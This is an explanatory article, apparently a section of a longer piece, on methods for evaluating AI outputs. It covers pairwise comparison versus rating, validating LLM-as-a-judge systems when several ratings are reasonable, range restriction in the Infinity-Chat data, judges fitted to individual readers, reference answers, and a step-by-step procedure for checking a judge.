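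Benton and Gallacher's 2018 paper *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* used the same essays to test whether seeing two pieces side by side improves judgement. Seventeen examiners had already marked every essay in the ordinary way. For each comparison in the random-pairing study, the researchers looked up one examiner's marks for the two essays and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner. Scores from these reconstructed choices predicted the pupils' other results about as well as scores from the real comparisons. The benefit of comparative judgement therefore seems to come from combining many judgements with a statistical model, which can also be done with ordinary marks.

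Comparison was also less efficient in that study. A judge took 3.5 minutes to compare a pair and an examiner took about seven minutes to mark an essay, but each essay was compared more than 13 times. In total, the comparisons took about as long as marking every essay three times, and they predicted other results only as well as marking every essay twice. Fewer comparisons may be enough. In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) analysed 101 data sets and found that ten comparisons per piece generally suffice. They also recommend requiring a reliability of 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7.

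### When to compare and when to rate

Pairwise comparison is useful when someone has to choose between two options, such as which of two chatbots should write a shop's product descriptions. It also helps when two answers are close in quality, because a judge who would give two stories the same four out of five may still prefer one. It also works when judges can recognise quality but can't write down criteria for it, as with metaphors about time.

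A win rate counts all losses the same, so someone who needs to know whether an answer is good enough should have judges rate it. In GDPval, another group of experts rated work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. They most often judged it acceptable but weaker. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that included insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis.

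For requests like the one about the bad dinner, where people's values differ, judges may be indifferent between two answers or disagree about which is better. The comparison should offer "equally good" and "good in different ways" as separate options. If the researcher also records who cast each vote, a firm split between two groups of judges won't be mistaken for indifference.

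## Checking a language-model judge when several ratings are reasonable

Before relying on a language-model judge, researchers normally check it against human ratings. Several people rate the same few hundred answers, and the researchers take the majority rating for each answer as its label. The judge then rates the same answers, and its score is the share of labels it matches.

The majority vote treats every answer as if it had one correct rating. This does little harm when raters are checking whether a reply names the right capital of France. But suppose a chatbot advises the friend who ate the bad dinner to say, "It was a bit salty for me, but I loved being cooked for." The raters must answer yes or no to the question "Is this advice hurtful?" The remark might upset a nervous cook and amuse a confident one. The question doesn't describe the cook or define "hurtful", so one person may find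 both ratings reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy.

### Why raters disagree

Raters may read the question differently. One may take "hurtful" to mean intended to hurt, and another likely to hurt. Others may be careless and miss the second half of the remark. A rater who finds both ratings reasonable still has to pick one. Someone who gives people the benefit of the doubt will say "no", while someone more cautious will say "yes", even if they see the remark the same way.

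These causes need different remedies. Defining "hurtful" helps raters interpret it more similarly, and adding raters averages out random mistakes. But if most people answer "no" when unsure, adding raters won't remove that bias.

Guerdan and colleagues therefore propose asking for response sets, in which raters mark every rating they find reasonable. A yes-or-no question has three possible sets: only "yes", only "no", or both. The forced choices that a researcher observes are then

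*O* = *F*(*Eθ*).

Here *θ* gives the share of people who would hold each response set after careful thought, *E* describes the effect of carelessness, and *F* describes how people pick one rating from their set. Differences in how people read the question and in what they value both affect *θ*.

### How identical views can look different

Suppose 60% of raters accept both "yes" and "no" for the advice about the salt, and the other 40% accept only "no". When they have to choose, the people who accept both say "yes" 20% of the time. Judge A holds the same mixture of views across repeated runs, but resolves its doubts towards "yes" 80% of the time. If nobody is careless, the shares of "yes" are

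people: 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%

judge A: 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%.

Judge B never accepts both ratings. It accepts only "yes" in 12% of runs and only "no" in the rest.

| Invented figures | People | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only "no" | 40% | 40% | 88% |
| Accept both | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Accept only "yes" | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Say "yes" when forced to choose | 12% | 48% | 12% |
| Find "yes" reasonable | 60% | 60% | 12% |

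The majority label is "no". If the researcher runs each judge once, judge A has a 52% chance of matching the label and judge B an 88% chance, so B does better on the usual check. Suppose a company wants to block advice that at least half of people could reasonably call hurtful. It would block this reply if it used people's response sets or judge A's, but not if it used judge B's.

Keeping the full distribution of forced choices instead of the majority label does not help here. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between two distributions, is 0 for judge B, a perfect match, and about 0.30 for judge A. Comparing response sets reverses the ranking. For each rating, Guerdan and colleagues take the difference between the share of people who accept it and the share of the judge's runs that accept it, then square these differences and add them up. The total is 0 for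 judge A and 0.48² + 0.12² = 0.24 for judge B.

Forced choices alone cannot reveal the problem, because many views produce the same 12%. It could mean that 12% of people accept only "yes", or that everyone accepts both answers and picks "yes" 12% of the time. Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can recover response sets from forced choices only if every possible set has its own option. For a yes-or-no question, it is enough to add "maybe" and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

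Response sets also separate a rater's doubt from disagreement between raters. Either can produce an even split of forced choices or a 50% win rate. A better definition or more context might settle the doubt, but disagreement may come from a difference in values that no rewording will remove.

### How much the choice of check matters

Guerdan and colleagues tested the idea on 11 existing rating tasks, such as whether a comment is toxic or a summary is fluent. They measured how well a judge chosen by each kind of check would filter text and estimate how common a property is. In the final version of the study, which used nine commercial models as judges, those chosen with the usual forced-choice checks performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets.

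The August 2025 text, which had eight judges and a maximum of 30%, describes the toxicity case in detail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's forced choices, and Mistral Small came seventh. But Mistral Small was best when measured against response sets, and Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were. This reversal did not occur on every task. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, the same judge came first on a forced-choice measure and at estimating how common the property was.

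The researchers simulated the human response sets in these experiments because the existing data contained only forced choices. They used β for the chance that someone who picked the negative rating would also have accepted the positive one. In the invented example, 88% of people said "no", and 48% of all people said "no" but would have accepted either rating, so β is 0.48 / 0.88, or 0.55. For real judges rating the fluency of summaries, β ranged from about 0.10 to 0.53. The researchers tried human values across the range they had found for the judges. The experiments therefore show how far the usual check could mislead if people behave somewhat like the judges, but not how far it misleads with real people.

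The simulation also applied one β to every item in a task, though real raters would presumably have more doubts about some replies than about others. A single value can be badly wrong for easy items. If every rater says that a plainly kind reply isn't hurtful, a β of 0.55 still implies that 55% of them would accept "hurtful".

Finally, the experiments scored every judge by its response sets, even those selected by a forced-choice check. A company that checks a judge with forced choices will probably also use it that way, and its losses could be larger or smaller than the study suggests. The format also affects decisions when the judge is in use. If the company made Judge A in the example choose, it would output "yes" in only 48% of runs, just too few for the reply to be blocked.

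### Objections to response sets

Raters who can mark several options might mark all of them, which would make the ratings uninformative. In notes published with the study's code, Guerdan and colleagues reply that forcing a choice only hides the uncertainty. With response sets, whoever uses the judge can resolve it by setting a threshold. A service for children might block a reply if 20% of raters consider "hurtful" a reasonable rating, while a forum for comedians might require 90%.

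According to the notes, response sets might also take raters longer when there are many options, but could save effort on yes-or-no questions because raters don't have to settle close calls. The notes add that this needs more research. The framework does not cover continuous scales, such as factual accuracy from 1 to 100.

A researcher who already has thousands of forced choices can keep them and add about 100 paired ratings, each with a forced choice and a response set for the same item. In the simulations, this was enough to estimate the link between the two formats and select judges almost as well as with complete data. In the salt example, an estimated β of 0.55 would give 0.12 + 0.55 × 0.88, or about 60%, as the share of people who find "yes" reasonable, which is correct. But the method assumes that β is constant, which was true of the simulated data, so it may work less well on real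 ratings. Collecting pairs for both easy and contested items would show whether β varies between them.

### The Infinity-Chat ratings

Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human labels, with enough ratings per answer to study disagreement directly. For 50 of their open-ended queries, 25 people rated each of 15 responses from 1 to 5, which gave 18,750 labels. For each query, 25 people also compared each of ten pairs of responses, which gave the other 12,500.

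Jiang and colleagues compared the average human ratings with three kinds of automatic score: ratings from four language-model judges, scores from six reward models (which developers use to score answers during training), and scores based on how predictable each response was to 56 other language models. All three correlated less well with human ratings when the responses were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. The researchers conclude that automatic scorers are poorly calibrated on such answers, and warn that training with them may favour one answer over others that people like just as much.

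The weaker correlations alone don't establish this, because selecting similar answers lowers almost any correlation, an effect statisticians call range restriction. For example, height predicts success at basketball quite well among all adults, but much less well among professional players, who are nearly all tall. Jiang and colleagues selected similar responses by removing those with unusually high or low human ratings. If the middle half of the average ratings lay between 3.2 and 4.0, the strictest version of their rule would keep only responses rated between 2.8 and 4.4.

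Reliability between judges falls for the same reason when answers vary less in quality. With *A* again for the variance in quality and *E* for the variance of the errors, the correlation between scores and quality is

*r* = √(*A* / (*A* + *E*)).

When *A* and *E* are both 1, the correlation is 0.71. If the answers are chosen to be more similar and *A* drops to 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.45, even though the judge makes the same errors.

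Range restriction probably also affects the responses that people disagree about. A response can average 4.9 out of 5 only if nearly everyone gives it a 5, so the responses with the most disagreement tend to have averages near the middle. Their averages are also less precise. If 25 people's ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5, their average has a standard error of 0.28 points, which is large when most of the averages being compared lie within half a point of each other. The strictest of these selections also kept only 15 of the 750 responses (2%).

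Jiang and colleagues got consistent results when they selected similar answers in other ways, so the result is less likely to come from one odd selection rule. However, every such selection narrows the range of answers.

### Comparing the judge with a held-out person

To test whether similar answers are harder for a judge than for people, a researcher can set aside one of the 25 raters and correlate that rater's scores with the average of the other 24, first on all the answers and then on the similar ones. She repeats this for each rater and compares the results with the judge's.

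The figures below are invented and leave out any error in the other raters' average. The individual person's error variance is 2, and judge D's rises from 1 to 4 on similar answers.

| Who scores the answers | Correlation, all answers | Correlation, similar answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge C, equally accurate on both | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Judge D, less accurate on similar answers | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| One held-out person | 0.58 | 0.33 |

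Both judges' correlations fall, and so does the person's. Judge C's correlation is still higher than the person's, but judge D's is now lower, which is evidence of a real weakness in judge D. The Infinity-Chat ratings allow this comparison because each item has 25 of them.

The warning that scorers favour one of several equally liked answers needs a different test. Suppose people give two metaphors about time the same average rating, 4.1, but a reward model scores them far apart. A researcher can collect many such pairs and measure the typical gap between the reward model's scores. To get a human baseline, she can split the raters into two groups, use the first group's ratings to pick pairs with equal averages, and measure the gap between the second group's averages for those pairs. If the reward model's gaps are much larger on a comparable scale, its scores reflect distinctions that people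 as a group do not make.

### Judges fitted to one person

When readers' tastes differ, the average rating may match nobody's, so a judge that predicts it accurately may still be of little use. A judge fitted to each reader could predict that reader's ratings instead.

*Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* tests a way to predict individual experts' verdicts. It uses 720 verdicts from *Art or Artifice?*, on questions such as whether a story's theme is original. A first model measures how much an expert's written explanation changes its prediction of the verdict. A second model receives this "curiosity score", along with the story and the question, and predicts what the expert decided. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, Cohen's kappa between predictions and verdicts was 0.43, compared with 0.17 for ordinary fine-tuning. The predictions' correlation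 with the verdicts was 0.61, compared with 0.24 for GPT-5 when given one example by the same expert.

These figures may be inflated. The curiosity score uses the expert's explanation of the same verdict the judge is supposed to predict. Anyone who reads "the theme is a cliché" can guess that the expert answered "no". The paper doesn't make clear whether the explanation is still available during testing. If it is, the result shows that a model can infer a verdict from the reasons given for it, which is much easier than predicting an expert's view of a new story.

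It is also unclear whether the judge learned individual experts' tastes. The experts are labelled only 1 to 3, but ten experts rated the stories in the original study, so "Expert 2" could be different people for different stories. A more convincing test would give each person a permanent label, hold out whole stories, and provide no explanations for those stories. It should also compare the judge with a simple rule that predicts each expert's usual answer, because an expert who says "no" to 80% of questions is easy to predict without reading the stories.

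The accuracy expected of a fitted judge should also depend on how consistent the reader is. If she rereads the same stories a month later and repeats only 80% of her verdicts, a judge that matches 78% of them is doing very well. But a judge can predict a person's verdicts accurately even when those verdicts are poor. For example, a judge fitted to someone who enjoys flattery will favour flattering advice.

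### Grading without a reference answer

Some disagreements between judges and people are errors, and these depend partly on what information the judge is given. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, judges grading exam answers without a rubric gave higher scores and agreed less with one another. With the rubric, differences between judges accounted for 0.2% of the variation in scores. Nearly all of the rubric's benefit came from the official answer it contained.

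*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares how much different kinds of help improve a judge's accuracy. On 500 pairs, a judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with relevant background knowledge and 0.919 with a reference answer instead. Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on correct cases and its accuracy on faulty ones, so guessing scores 0.5.

Giving a language-model judge a rubric and source text does not always remove its leniency. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a chatbot that answers students' policy questions, with both GPT-5.4 and people grading the answers. GPT-5.4 had the same rubric as the human raters and the text the chatbot had retrieved, but it still gave an average of 1.44 out of 2 for correctness, compared with 1.24 from people. The average scores for whether the retrieved text supported the answers were almost equal, at 1.67 and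 1.63. Yet kappa was only 0.40, so the judge and the people often gave different scores to the same answer.

Average scores were also misleading in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), where four of five judges were more lenient than human experts. Grok 4.3's scores were only about two points too high on average because its overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out. Its typical error was 13 points, the largest of the five.

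A reference answer can make a judge too strict. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, studied factual questions whose lists of accepted answers were incomplete. A judge that saw only the list and had to mark each answer right or wrong took an average of 0.20 points out of 1 from correct answers, while giving wrong answers an average of only 0.03. The researchers' own grader accepted answers that matched the list and checked the others against facts retrieved from Wikipedia. It took only 0.08 points from correct answers but gave 0.07 to wrong ones.

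A reference answer can also distract a judge from better evidence. In another test in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, judges had to find errors in individual sentences. A judge wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences when it had only the source article, and 70% when it also had a reference answer.

These studies concern tasks where the right answers are largely a matter of fact. A judge is probably more likely to be too strict on open-ended tasks, where no list of good answers can be complete. Showing the judge several good replies that disagree with one another, and telling it that others may be just as good, should reduce this risk. A researcher can test this by having the judge rate replies that people rated highly but that resemble none of the examples.

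### A procedure for checking a judge

A company that wants to use a judge to block hurtful advice could check it as follows.

1. Decide what the ratings are for. The company sets its threshold in advance, for example by blocking replies that at least half of raters could reasonably call hurtful.
2. Clarify the question. A definition and some context about the people involved will remove part of the disagreement. An option for "both are reasonable" records the doubt that remains.
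3. Collect human response sets. Raters work alone, without seeing the judge's scores, and rate some of the replies again later so that the company can estimate carelessness.
4. Run the judge in the format that the company will use. It should rate each reply several times, since Haldar and Hockenmaier, in *Rating Roulette*, found that judges' scores can vary greatly between runs.
5. Compare decisions. The company counts the harmless replies that the judge would block separately from the hurtful ones it would let through, because the two errors have different costs.
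6. Compare the judge with people. If half of the human panel makes the same decision as the other half on 85% of replies, a judge that matches a half-panel on 83% is doing about as well as another group of people.
7. Repeat the last two steps for contested replies alone. A judge can do well overall because most replies are easy.

Feng and colleagues show how to do the third step with fewer human ratings. They finalised the scores of 998 answers before any human labelling. People then labelled all 167 answers on which the new grader disagreed with any of three standard judges, and a random 233 of the other 831. The analysis gave the randomly chosen answers more weight so that they also represented the unlabelled ones.

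Without such weights, the error rate would be misleading. Suppose two candidate judges disagree on 200 of 1,000 replies. People rate all 200, plus 100 of the other 800. The first judge is wrong on 80 of the 200 and on 5 of the 100. Its unweighted error rate is 85 / 300, or 28%. But each of the five errors in the sample of 100 represents eight among the 800, so its estimated error rate on all 1,000 replies is (80 + 40) / 1,000, or 12%.

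If the judge passes the check on easy replies but fails it on contested ones, the company can use it for the easy replies and send the rest to people. The company then needs a way to identify contested replies without asking people first. It could use the judge's response sets, since the judge may mark both ratings as reasonable on the replies that people find doubtful. The company can check how often this happens against the human ratings from the third step.
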